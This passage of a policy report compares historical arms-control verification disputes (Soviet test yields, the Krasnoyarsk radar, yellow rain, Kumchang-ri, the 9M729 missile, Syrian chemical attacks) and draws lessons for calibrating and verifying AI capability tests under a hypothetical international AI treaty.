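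Inspectors would also have less time. After a four-year absence, the IAEA had spent nearly four months in Iraq and expected to need two or three more, or about six in all. A team that arrived three months into B's 290-day training run and took six months would finish only a few weeks before the run did. An inspectorate already in B's declared data centres, with a record of their chips and ordinary work, could start from a much better position than inspectors did in Iraq in November 2002.

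## Disputes over a measured limit: nuclear test yields

From the mid-1970s to 1990, Washington and Moscow disagreed about the size of Soviet underground nuclear tests in Kazakhstan. The tests were legal, and both sides agreed that they were happening. This dispute is closer to one over an AI system's score than the dispute over Iraq, which was about whether weapons existed.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed on 3 July 1974, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had ratified it by the late 1980s, but both said they were keeping to the limit. In March 1987, the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation". Most of the evidence was seismic. According to *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, it was easy to detect such a large test and distinguish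 it from an earthquake, but estimating its yield had been "remarkably contentious".

### From a tremor to a yield

An underground explosion sends out P waves, which are compression waves that travel through the body of the Earth. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, explains how analysts turn them into a magnitude. At each station they measure the size of the wave, A, and the time it takes to complete one cycle, T. The magnitude is

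m = log10(A/T) + B,

where B corrects for the station's distance from the explosion. Analysts then average the results from many stations.

To get from magnitude to yield, they need explosions whose yield they already know. American seismologists had these mainly from Nevada, with a few from French tests in the Sahara. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give this formula for larger Nevada tests, with the yield Y in kilotons:

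log10(Y) = 1.25m − 4.95

The formula works in Nevada, where the rock deep below the test site is unusually hot and absorbs much of the P waves' energy. The rock below the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is old and cold and transmits the waves well, so the same bomb produces a higher magnitude there. Evernden and Marsh put the difference at 0.45 units, which an analyst has to subtract from the Soviet magnitude before using the Nevada formula.

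Suppose the Soviet Union tested a bomb of exactly 150 kilotons. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so an explosion of that size in Nevada would have a magnitude of (2.176 + 4.95) / 1.25, or 5.70. At Semipalatinsk it would have a magnitude of 6.15. An analyst who put 6.15 into the Nevada formula would get a yield of about 550 kilotons, and a legal test would appear to be more than three and a half times the limit.

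| Correction subtracted | Apparent yield of a 150-kiloton Soviet test |
|---|---|
| None | 550 kilotons |
| 0.20 | 310 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 200 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 150 kilotons |

One early Soviet explosion provides a rough check. In January 1965, Soviet engineers used a nuclear device to dig a reservoir at Shagan River, part of the Semipalatinsk site. Ringdal and Marshall (1989), in *Yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions at the Shagan River Test*, used published measurements of the crater to estimate a yield of 111 kilotons. They put the magnitude at 6.00, after adjusting for the explosion breaking the surface. The Nevada formula gives 355 kilotons for that magnitude. Subtracting 0.45 from the magnitude first gives 97 kilotons, and subtracting 0.35 gives 130, so the crater suggests a correction of about 0.4. This is only one explosion, and the adjustment was approximate,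 but the result is hard to reconcile with a correction of zero.

### Why the correction was disputed

Seismologists could estimate the correction without visiting Kazakhstan. An explosion also produces waves that travel along the Earth's surface and mostly avoid the hot rock under Nevada. Evernden and Marsh compared the two kinds of wave for 33 Soviet tests and found that uncorrected P waves gave yields three to four times as large as surface waves did. P-wave travel times to different stations gave a separate estimate of the correction, again about 0.45.

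According to Evernden and Marsh, Defense Department studies had shown the need for a correction in the early 1970s, but the government accepted this only in 1977 and then chose a correction of 0.20, although it had evidence for at least 0.40. Evernden had written some of that early research, so he was a party to the dispute. But the Office of Technology Assessment supports the main point, reporting that government-sponsored panels of seismologists repeatedly recommended a larger correction and that the government raised it several times. The government also kept the exact numbers in its formula secret, so outside seismologists could not reproduce an official yield.

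People who suspected cheating had another argument, which did not depend on the correction for rock type. The largest magnitudes at Semipalatinsk rose from about 5.8 just after the limit took effect in 1976 to about 6.2 a few years later. By the slope of the Nevada formula, a rise of 0.4 means a yield about 3.2 times as large, so if the first tests were at the limit, the later ones were about 470 kilotons. But nobody had established that the first tests were at the limit. With a correction of 0.45, the first tests come out at about 55 kilotons and the later ones at about 170. Magnitudes may have risen because the Soviet Union moved its larger tests to Semipalatinsk from its Arctic site, Novaya Zemlya.

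Even with the larger correction, some Soviet tests appeared to slightly exceed the 150-kiloton limit. Evernden and Marsh estimated an average of about 175 kilotons for the largest ones. They expected seismological details to explain the excess and saw no technical advantage in testing at 175 kilotons rather than 150. Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, and his colleagues used P waves alone to estimate an average of 153 kilotons for the six largest tests in eastern Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986.

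These results differ more than they appear to. Sykes and his colleagues used a correction for the rock of only 0.35, which would have raised Evernden and Marsh's average to about 230 kilotons if applied to their data. Neither group thought the Soviet Union was cheating, yet their formulas gave yields that differed by a factor of about one and a half. The two governments would have had to agree on the whole calculation, not just that correction.

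### Errors that average out and errors that don't

The US government usually described its yield estimates as accurate to within a factor of two. If its best estimate for a test was 150 kilotons, the real yield would be between 75 and 300 kilotons in 95% of cases. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that newer seismic methods could reduce this to a factor of about 1.5, and that calibration at the Soviet site could reduce it to 1.3. At a factor of 1.3, the range for the same estimate would be about 115 to 195 kilotons.

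Some of this error is random, and averaging over more tests reduces it. If the Soviet Union conducted ten tests of the same size, and each estimate had a random error of up to a factor of two, the average would be accurate to within a factor of about 1.25. But a wrong correction for the rock would move all ten estimates in the same direction. Analysts who subtracted 0.20 instead of the correct 0.45 would double every yield estimate, and more tests would increase their confidence without reducing this error.

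Random error also makes some legal tests look illegal. If a country tests at exactly the 150-kiloton limit, about half its tests will appear to exceed it. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could have central estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. About the same number of American tests had central estimates above the limit when analysts treated them the same way. The overall pattern was consistent with Soviet compliance. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons and had no obvious reason to favor the Soviet Union, reached the same conclusion.

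That pattern can't rule out a few tests slightly over the limit. The negotiators had expected this problem, partly because a new device may explode with more force than its designers predict. They agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

### Which measurements each side would accept

The Reagan administration proposed using a system called CORRTEX at the test site to measure the yield of every test above 50 kilotons. It claimed the system was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for tests of that size. To use CORRTEX, engineers drill a hole near the one holding the bomb and lower an electrical cable into the new hole. The explosion's shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield.

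Soviet officials preferred seismic monitoring and resisted CORRTEX because it would have put American staff and equipment at their test site for every large explosion. The administration objected to relying on seismology alone because it considered a factor-of-two uncertainty too large. This was a reasonable complaint about the methods then in use, but the Office of Technology Assessment argued that calibrated seismology could match CORRTEX. Seismic stations could also monitor small tests and look for secret ones, which CORRTEX could not do.

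That last advantage made some people doubt the administration's motives. Better seismology would have made a much lower limit or a complete ban easier to verify, and the administration wanted to keep testing. Van der Vink wrote in *Nuclear Testing* in 1988 that the administration was trying to "push a test ban as far into the future as possible". He had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study and knew the technical dispute well, but he was also a critic of the policy.

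The treaty's protocol already contained a partial remedy, requiring each country to provide geological data and the yields of two calibration explosions from every geologically distinct testing area. But these exchanges would begin only after ratification, and the Senate was withholding its consent partly because American analysts could not measure Soviet yields well enough. The protocol also gave neither side a way to check the yields the other reported.

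Scientists outside government made the first move in 1986, when the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismic stations near Semipalatinsk. The stations could record distant earthquakes, so scientists could learn how well the local rock transmitted P waves without exploding a bomb. When Soviet testing resumed in 1987, the Soviet government had the stations switched off during tests, so they could not measure yields directly. But the project showed that the government would allow American scientists to work close to its main test site.

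In December 1987, the American and Soviet governments agreed to measure explosions at each other's sites, in what they called the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The governments had planned for yields between 100 and 150 kilotons, and a later seismic estimate put the Soviet test at 112. For the first time, American analysts had an explosion in Soviet rock whose yield they had measured themselves.

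George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a new protocol on 1 June 1990. For tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, it allowed the other side to take measurements at the site and to record the explosion at seismic stations inside the host country. Each government therefore got the method it preferred and accepted the one it had resisted. The protocol also allowed on-site inspections for tests above 35 kilotons. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990) followed more than two years of research into the accuracy of the measurements and the risk of espionage.

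The treaty came into force on 11 December 1990. The Soviet Union had held its last nuclear test that October, so the new rules never applied to a Soviet explosion. Seismologists later found that the largest underground test at Shagan River had a yield of 193 kilotons and took place in July 1973, a year before the treaty was signed.

### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

A recent accusation involves a much smaller signal. On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted secret nuclear tests, including one on 22 June 2020. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which both countries have signed but not ratified, bans every nuclear explosion, however small. Analysts therefore do not have to show that a test exceeded a particular yield, but the smaller the explosion, the harder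 it is to establish that a nuclear test took place.

Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave more detail on 17 February, the Deccan Chronicle reported in *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*. A seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 720 kilometres away at Lop Nur, the Chinese test site. Yeaw said it was a single explosion and did not look like an earthquake or mining. He also said China had used decoupling, which means exploding a device in a large underground chamber to muffle the seismic waves.

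The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusation "entirely unfounded" and said the United States was inventing an excuse to resume its own tests. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japanese foreign-policy institute JIIA, points out that President Trump had ordered in October 2025 that nuclear testing begin. That order is a reason to examine the American claim carefully, but it is not evidence of what caused the signal.

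The station belongs to the monitoring network of the test-ban organisation in Vienna. The organisation's head, Robert Floyd, said the station had recorded "two very small seismic events" 12 seconds apart, whereas Yeaw had described one explosion. Floyd added that the network can detect explosions of 500 tonnes or more and that both events were far below that level. The seismic data alone could not establish their cause with confidence.

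The possible yield depends heavily on whether China used a chamber. With the correction for Semipalatinsk, Evernden and Marsh's formula gives a yield of about 8 tons of TNT for a magnitude of 2.75. They intended the formula for much larger explosions in different rock, so this estimate is rough. In a 1966 American experiment in a Mississippi salt cavity, decoupling made the signal about 70 times weaker. A similar effect at Lop Nur would raise the estimate to about 600 tons. Tong Zhao, a specialist in Chinese nuclear policy, told NPR that a large cavity could hide an explosion of hundreds of tons or even a kiloton (Connecticut Public, 2026).

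Independent analysts could examine some of the evidence but did not settle the question. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, also found a small signal from the Lop Nur region but cautioned that it could not determine the location precisely, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez of CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared images of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They considered the images inconclusive, since a test could have taken place elsewhere on the site or left no visible trace. JIIA noted that nobody had announced finding radioactive particles, which would be much more direct evidence of a nuclear explosion.

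The US government may have better evidence. Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether it had intelligence beyond the seismic readings. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish research institute PISM, notes that a 2020 State Department report referred authorised readers to highly classified material about Chinese testing. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (August 2026), a German analysis from SWP, argues that China has strong incentives to gather more test data because it has held comparatively few tests. That makes the accusation more plausible, but the public evidence does not show that the event on 22 June was nuclear.

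The Arms Control Association cites a 2020 report by two experts at Livermore's Center for Global Security Research, which suggested that calibrating with signals from past tests at a site might make it possible to detect new ones as small as a few tons. But a muffled explosion may not resemble an ordinary one closely enough for the comparison to be conclusive.

On 30 September 2026, the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off conventional explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the experiment as an imitation of the method China allegedly used. The experiment took place almost eight months after the accusation. Unless the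 rock was similar to that at Lop Nur, American analysts would have to correct for the difference, as they did for Semipalatinsk.

### Calibrating AI tests before an accusation

Running an AI test a thousand times would remove most of the random error, but not a difference caused by the testers' tools or computing budgets. That difference requires calibration, as did the difference between the rock at the Nevada and Semipalatinsk test sites.

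The agreed open-weight models suggested earlier could provide it, if A and B both tested the same five before the treaty took effect. Suppose A's scores were always about 8 points higher than B's because A used better tools. The two governments could then define the line on A's scale, say at 60 points. If A later gave B's secret model 66 points and B gave it 58, they would know that the results agreed and that the model was above the line. If the difference instead varied between 2 and 14 points, they would learn that the test was too unreliable for a treaty in time to choose another.

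The reference models would have to resemble the models governments were worried about. Ringdal and Marshall found that P-wave magnitudes, relative to those of another kind of seismic wave, differed by about 0.15 units between the northeast and southwest of the Shagan River test site. If the P waves caused this difference, a single correction for the whole site could misstate the relative yields of two tests by a factor of about 1.5. Later work found a difference roughly half as large. For AI, a comparison based on small models that answer exam questions might not carry over to a large model that can spend days breaking into a network.

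A and B would also each need to take their own measurements of the reference models. The 1974 protocol would have made American analysts rely on yields reported by Moscow, whereas the Joint Verification Experiment let them measure yields themselves. Likewise, A should run its own tests on the same files as B rather than accept B's scores. Both should publish their method for converting one scale to the other so that C can repeat the calculation. They could also agree in advance how to treat a small, accidental breach, such as a model that turns out slightly more capable than its developer expected.

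Calibration would work less well for AI than it did for nuclear tests, because seismologists could compare their estimates with a better measurement. Radiochemical analysis of the debris can determine a bomb's yield to within about 10%. Nothing comparable exists for AI capability, so A and B could agree closely on a model's score and both miss something it can do. Models and testing tools also change within months, whereas the rock under Semipalatinsk stayed the same for decades, so A and B would have to repeat the comparison regularly.

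They could start before they had a treaty. Daley notes that an international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the test-ban treaty's monitoring system. He thinks AI needs much shorter cycles and suggests starting with parallel national exercises or unofficial ones, before governments commit to positions. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent described in November 2026 could include such an exercise, in which American and Chinese testers would run the same tests on the same open-weight models and compare results.

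## Disputes over whether a banned activity took place

Washington and Moscow at least agreed that the explosions at Semipalatinsk had happened. More often, the accused government denies the violation altogether, as Iraq did, and other governments have to decide whether to believe it. In one of the five disputes below, the accused government eventually confessed. In another, the accuser sent an inspection team, which found empty tunnels. In the other three, at least one of the governments involved never changed its account.

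### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In July 1983, an American satellite photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Under the 1972 ABM Treaty, each country could build new early-warning radars, which detect incoming missiles, only on the edge of its territory and facing outwards. These limits made the radars less useful for guiding interceptors. The radar was almost 3,000 miles from the north-eastern Soviet border, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

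The radar's location was soon undisputed, but the two governments disagreed about its purpose. The treaty made an exception for radars that track objects in space, and Soviet officials said this was one of them. American officials replied that the antenna's direction was suited to spotting missiles, not tracking objects in space. Some also said the radar could be the "battle manager" of a nationwide missile defence, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reported. The photographs could not establish that, but the accusation of a treaty violation did not depend on it, because even an ordinary early-warning radar was illegal in that place.

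Outsiders got their first good look at the site in 1987. In April, *Jane's Defence Weekly* published a picture from a Swedish company that sold satellite images, and it appeared to confirm the American claim, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987). In September, Soviet officials gave visiting American congressmen a tour of the unfinished site. The Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* described such tours as almost unheard of and raised the possibility that this one was a way to admit a mistake without saying so.

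Moscow responded publicly with its own accusations. Soviet talking points titled *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty* objected to a large new American radar at Thule in Greenland, and Soviet officials also objected to one planned at Fylingdales in England. Washington said it was only modernising old stations. The Soviet complaint had some merit, since neither site is on the edge of American territory, but it did not make the Krasnoyarsk radar legal. Soviet officials had already conceded in an internal note of December 1986 that the Krasnoyarsk radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inland.

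In July 1988, the Soviet Union offered to dismantle the radar if the United States promised to observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years (Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*). The Reagan administration refused to give anything in return for correcting a violation. In October 1989, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was an "open violation" of the treaty (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). The Soviet Union then dismantled the radar.

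The confession came after a change in the Soviet government, with little new evidence since 1983. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted more arms agreements, and Shevardnadze acknowledged that the radar had made Washington wary of signing them. American photographs made the denial harder to maintain but were not enough to bring about the confession.

The direction an antenna faces is also visible from space and is good evidence of its purpose, which made this case easier than one about a data centre would be.

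### "Yellow rain"

On 13 September 1981, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal poisons to its allies in Laos and Cambodia for use as weapons. This would have violated the 1972 convention on biological and toxin weapons. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) counts about 400 alleged attacks in the reports that Haig and his successor, George Shultz, sent to Congress. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, was the leading critic of the accusation, so the account comes from one side of the dispute, but it draws heavily on declassified US government files.

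The accusers had three kinds of evidence. Refugees described a yellow liquid that fell from aircraft like rain and made people vomit, bleed and die. Many were Hmong, a highland people whom the CIA had recruited to fight in Laos. Some refugees handed over leaves and stones with yellow spots. A University of Minnesota laboratory then reported finding trichothecenes, a family of fungal poisons, in some of the samples and in the blood and urine of alleged victims. In February 1982, American intelligence agencies conceded that they lacked scientific proof of the Soviet role but called the case "thoroughly convincing" (Tucker, 2001, *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy*).

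A month earlier, a scientist at Porton Down, a British defence laboratory, had put one of the samples under a microscope and seen that it was mostly pollen. Laboratories in several countries then examined at least 100 samples of the yellow material and found the same thing every time. American officials then suggested that the Soviet Union had added pollen to carry the poison into people's lungs. Sharon Watson, the military toxicologist who had first proposed fungal poisons, called it "a very clever, clever mixture".

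Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia. No two spots, even on the same leaf, contained the same mixture of pollen, which would be strange if the material had been made in a Soviet factory. Thomas Seeley, a Yale zoologist who had studied Asian honeybees, concluded from a description of the spots that they were bee droppings. The pollen grains were hollow, as they are after a bee has digested them.

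Seeley, Meselson and a Thai bee expert, Pongthep Akratanakul, went to Thailand in March 1984 to see whether bees could produce anything like rain. Near Chiang Mai, they watched large numbers of wild honeybees leave their nests and fly too high to be easily seen. Within minutes, the bees had covered an acre or more with hundreds of thousands of yellow spots. In 1976, Chinese villagers had mistaken a similar shower for poison from aircraft.

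The bees explained the spots but not the trichothecenes that Minnesota had reported, so the remaining question was whether Minnesota's results were right. A US Army laboratory found no trichothecenes in 251 environmental samples from alleged attacks, and Porton Down found none in about 70 samples. Both laboratories had part of the sample in which Minnesota had reported its highest concentration, and neither could confirm the result.

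Supporters of the accusation said the poisons had decayed before the other laboratories tested for them. Tucker cites a US Navy researcher who found that trichothecenes can disappear from the surface of a leaf in less than a week. However, the Minnesota laboratory received the sample that gave its highest reading seven months after the alleged attack. If the poisons decay that quickly, it is hard to see why so much was left.

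The control samples, which came from people who had not been exposed, were more damaging because they showed how often the test gave a positive result for some other reason. A 1987 report by an analyst at the military's own medical intelligence centre listed positive results for 24 of 146 controls, or about 16%. The laboratory may have contaminated the samples, or people may have eaten mouldy food. In either case, a positive result was not evidence of an attack, and the analyst concluded that the government could not use the blood and urine samples to show that one had occurred.

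An AI testing body could protect itself in a similar way, by running the same test on a model that certainly lacks the ability in question, without the testers knowing which model is which. If A's testers reported that B's model could break into a power grid, other governments should ask whether the testers had run this check.

The interviews were unreliable too. In 1979, an army team had let its interpreters select only refugees who said they had witnessed attacks, which left out anyone who might have contradicted them. A joint team from the State and Defense Departments began checking the stories in late 1983. One man who had claimed to have seen six people die in a chemical attack now said he had heard about it from others. A Hmong resistance leader had lived for eight years on the mountain where most of the attacks in Laos had supposedly happened and had never experienced one. The refugees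 had certainly suffered from bombs, disease and a long flight through the jungle, but the team could not confirm that chemical weapons had harmed them. The government never announced this, and Meselson and Robinson learned of it from telegrams released under the Freedom of Information Act.

The United Nations sent its own experts, but Laos and Vietnam kept them away from the alleged attack sites. In December 1982, the experts reported that the allegations had not been proven but that they could not dismiss the circumstantial evidence. Australia was openly sceptical of the allegations. Canada, Britain and France publicly supported the United States, although the British and French defence laboratories found no trichothecenes.

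The Soviet Union denied the allegations and claimed that American herbicides had cleared the way for a grass on which poisonous fungi grew, and that the wind had carried the spores into Laos and Cambodia. Scientists thought this theory was far-fetched, and it made the Soviet Union look guilty even though its denial was probably true.

By 2008, the United States had still not withdrawn the accusation. When Meselson presented the bee evidence in 1984, a State Department official answered that there was plenty of other evidence "collected from other means and methods", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Prof Renews Yellow Rain Controversy*. Outsiders have not been able to assess that other evidence. Tucker regards the matter as unresolved and thinks some other chemical may have been used. That is possible, since nobody can disprove every one of the 400 reported attacks. But no one recovered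 a chemical shell or rocket from any of them, and almost no evidence still supports Haig's specific accusation.

### Kumchang-ri

In 1998, American intelligence was watching a large excavation at Kumchang-ri in North Korea, about 40 kilometres from the Nyongbyon nuclear centre. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, workers had removed enough soil to make room for a reactor or a plant for separating plutonium, and the dams and pipeline nearby could have been part of a cooling system. Either facility would have violated the 1994 deal that froze the country's nuclear programme. Quinones, who had previously worked on North Korea at the State Department, questioned the accusation that October in *North Korea's Underground Construction* (1998).

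North Korea said the site was related to national security but was not nuclear, and at one point its officials said it was for storing food. They also demanded $300 million to let Americans see it. Talks in Pyongyang in November 1998 ended without an agreement, but in March 1999 North Korea dropped its demand for cash and invited an American team. In return, the United States promised a pilot potato-growing project. North Korea also received 600,000 tons of food, worth about $300 million, through the World Food Programme and other organisations. The Arms Control Association notes that Washington insisted its food aid was strictly humanitarian.

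Fourteen Americans visited the site for three days in May 1999. They found a large complex of empty tunnels, most of them still bare rock. The State Department concluded that there was no reactor or plutonium plant, finished or under construction, and that the tunnels were the wrong size and shape for a reactor. A second team visited in May 2000 and found that nothing had changed, according to the *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

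Reporters asked whether North Korea could have emptied the site before the visitors arrived. James Rubin, the department's spokesman, dismissed the idea with a joke, according to the Acronym Institute. Unfinished rock is difficult to fake, because if North Korea had begun installing a reactor, it would have had to remove concrete, pipes and wiring without leaving a trace.

The American team worked for the accuser, as the Iraq Survey Group later did, so few people had reason to doubt it when it found nothing, even though no neutral inspector took part. If the team had reported a reactor, North Korea would have said the Americans were lying, and other governments might reasonably have wanted the IAEA to confirm the finding.

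The visit did not establish what the tunnels were for or what North Korea was doing elsewhere. In 2002, the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and in 2006 North Korea tested a nuclear bomb. The first visit took place six months after the failed talks, and B would need less time than that to empty a data centre.

### The 9M729 missile

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections ended in 2001, so the United States had only its own intelligence when it began to suspect that Russia was testing a banned cruise missile. American officials raised this with Russia in 2013 and accused it publicly in 2014, but they released almost no details. The missile's Russian name, 9M729, was not officially confirmed until December 2017, according to The Diplomat's *Revealed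 US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018).

Dan Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, finally explained the case in late 2018, in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*. The treaty allowed a country to test a longer-range missile from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Coats said Russia had tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to a range well over 500 kilometres, and then from a mobile launcher to a range below 500 kilometres. Each test could pass as legal, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range. B might use the same method by splitting one large training run into four.

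The argument depends on both tests involving the same missile. Coats published no photographs or flight data, so the public had to take his word that the missile was the same.

Russia denied the violation, asked how the United States had detected it, and accused Washington of breaking the treaty with armed drones, target missiles and a launcher used for missile defence. After American officials published the missile's name, Russia admitted that the missile existed but said its range was within the treaty's limit. The treaty's commission for compliance disputes met in 2016 and 2017 but did not resolve the matter.

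The United States showed its allies more than it showed the public, and Coats went to Europe to brief NATO officials before their foreign ministers met. On 4 December 2018, the ministers declared that "Allies have concluded" that Russia had built and deployed a missile that violated the treaty (Army Recognition, *NATO statement on INF treaty*, 2018). This went further than saying they trusted Washington, but it did not show how many allies had their own evidence. The allies had a reason to agree because they depended on American protection. Several also had a reason not to, because they wanted to save the treaty and the statement made it easier for President Trump to leave.

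In January 2019, Russia's defence ministry showed journalists and foreign military officers a launcher and a container for the missile at a display near Moscow, and gave the missile's range as 480 kilometres. The United States did not attend. The container showed roughly how big the missile was, but not how much fuel it carried or how far it had flown, and Russia never explained the long flights from the fixed launcher. The United States withdrew in August 2019, and the treaty ended.

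Better evidence has since appeared. Reuters' *Ukraine images indicate Russia used missile at heart of nuclear pact collapse* describes photographs of debris from Russian strikes on Ukraine, some of it marked 9M729. Jeffrey Lewis, an American missile specialist, and analysts at the defence intelligence company Janes thought the fragments probably came from that missile. Ukrainian prosecutors say a 9M729 fired on 5 October 2025 flew more than 1,200 kilometres, more than twice the old limit.

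This evidence has weaknesses. Reuters could not verify where or when the photographs were taken, and the distance figure comes from a country at war with Russia. Russia could also have improved the missile after the treaty ended in 2019. Even so, the simplest explanation is that the American accusation was right. Outsiders could not examine pieces of the missile until more than six years after the treaty ended.

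### Chemical attacks in Syria

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, hit the Damascus suburb of Eastern Ghouta. American intelligence blamed Bashar al-Assad's government and said that more than 1,000 people had died. The government blamed the rebels. UN inspectors who were already in Damascus confirmed the use of sarin, but their mandate did not allow them to say who had used it. British MPs voted against joining air strikes, partly because they remembered the claims about Iraq.

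Nevertheless, the threat of American strikes and pressure from Russia led Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and declare about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to destroy. But chemical attacks continued, often with chlorine, an industrial chemical that a country may own but not use as a weapon.

A joint team from the UN and the OPCW then had the power to assign blame. It found that the Syrian government had repeatedly used chlorine and had used sarin in April 2017. It also blamed the Islamic State group for mustard gas attacks, so it was not looking only for evidence against Assad. Russia, Assad's most powerful ally, vetoed an extension of the team's mandate, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Chemical weapons watchdog blames Syrian air force for Douma attack*. In 2018, OPCW members gave the organisation its own team to assign blame, a decision that no country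 could veto.

The most bitter argument was about Douma, a town near Damascus where dozens of people died on 7 April 2018. The United States, Britain and France relied on their own assessments that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons, and bombed sites in Syria a week later, before OPCW inspectors reached the town. In March 2019, the OPCW's fact-finding mission concluded that the attackers had probably used chlorine, but its mandate did not allow it to name them.

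Two months later, someone leaked a paper by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector and engineer. He thought the two gas cylinders were more likely to have been placed by hand than to have fallen from an aircraft. This would have implicated the rebels, who held the town at the time and had no aircraft. A second inspector complained that managers had removed doubts about chlorine from a draft report. Russia and Syria cited both men's claims as proof of a cover-up.

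An OPCW inquiry found in 2020 that the two inspectors had breached confidentiality, and the organisation's head said they had not seen all the evidence. But the inquiry was about the leaks, so it could not settle whether Henderson was right about the cylinders.

The attribution team dealt with that question more directly in its report on Douma (OPCW, 2023). The report describes test drops of cylinders, computer models of their fall, analyses of 70 samples and statements from 66 witnesses. The team found "reasonable grounds to believe" that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders and that chlorine from one of them had killed 43 people. It also investigated whether somebody had staged the scene and found no concrete information to support this. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would use, and Syria did not let the team visit the site,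 though the earlier mission had visited it. Still, this is much stronger public evidence than the three governments had offered when they bombed Syria.

The organisation would probably have been better off publishing Henderson's argument in 2019 together with its reply. Scientists often disagree about how a damaged cylinder landed. Keeping the disagreement private allowed Russia to present it as a scandal.

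The member states were responsible for judging compliance. In April 2021, after the attribution team's first findings about other attacks, they suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. They had never punished a member in this way before, but the suspension changed little. Assad's government never admitted the attacks or gave a complete account of its weapons.

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. In May 2026, they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reported. In August, the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 unfilled aerial bombs, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. The new government has its own reasons for blaming Assad, but the weapons are hard to explain any other way. They confirm that his declaration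 was false, but they don't show who attacked Douma. By August, only 7 of the 26 known problems with Syria's original declaration had been resolved.

Russia has not changed its position. At the Security Council in September 2026, its ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, accused the OPCW of politicising its work and spoke of "reasonable doubts" about its findings, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026). By then the Syrian government was helping the inspectors and preparing to put suspects on trial.

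### How the five disputes compare

| Dispute | Was the accusation right? | Could others check it? | Who accepted it? | Did compliance follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Yes, though not the claim about a "battle manager" | Yes, from 1987 | Eventually the Soviet Union itself | Yes, after six years |
| Yellow rain | Almost certainly not, as made | The samples, but not the attack sites | A few American allies | There was probably no violation to correct |
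| Kumchang-ri | No | Only the United States, after long negotiations | The United States dropped it | No violation was found at the site |
| 9M729 missile | Very probably | Allies saw secret evidence; the public had little before 2025 | NATO, but not Russia | No, and the treaty ended |
| Syrian chemical attacks | Yes, according to the OPCW | Yes, with limited access | Most OPCW members that voted, but not Russia or Assad's government | Partly in 2013–14, and more fully only after Assad fell |

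Three of the accusations were right or probably right, but only the one about Krasnoyarsk led the accused government to correct the whole violation. That took six years and required a change of Soviet leader. If B took as long, it would confess more than five years after finishing its 290-day training run.

Syria is the hardest case for people who expect independent findings to end disputes. Russia, which had an ally to protect, rejected the OPCW's conclusions much as it had rejected Western ones. But the findings mattered to countries that distrusted Washington and had no intelligence of their own, and probably contributed to the large majority in the 2021 vote.

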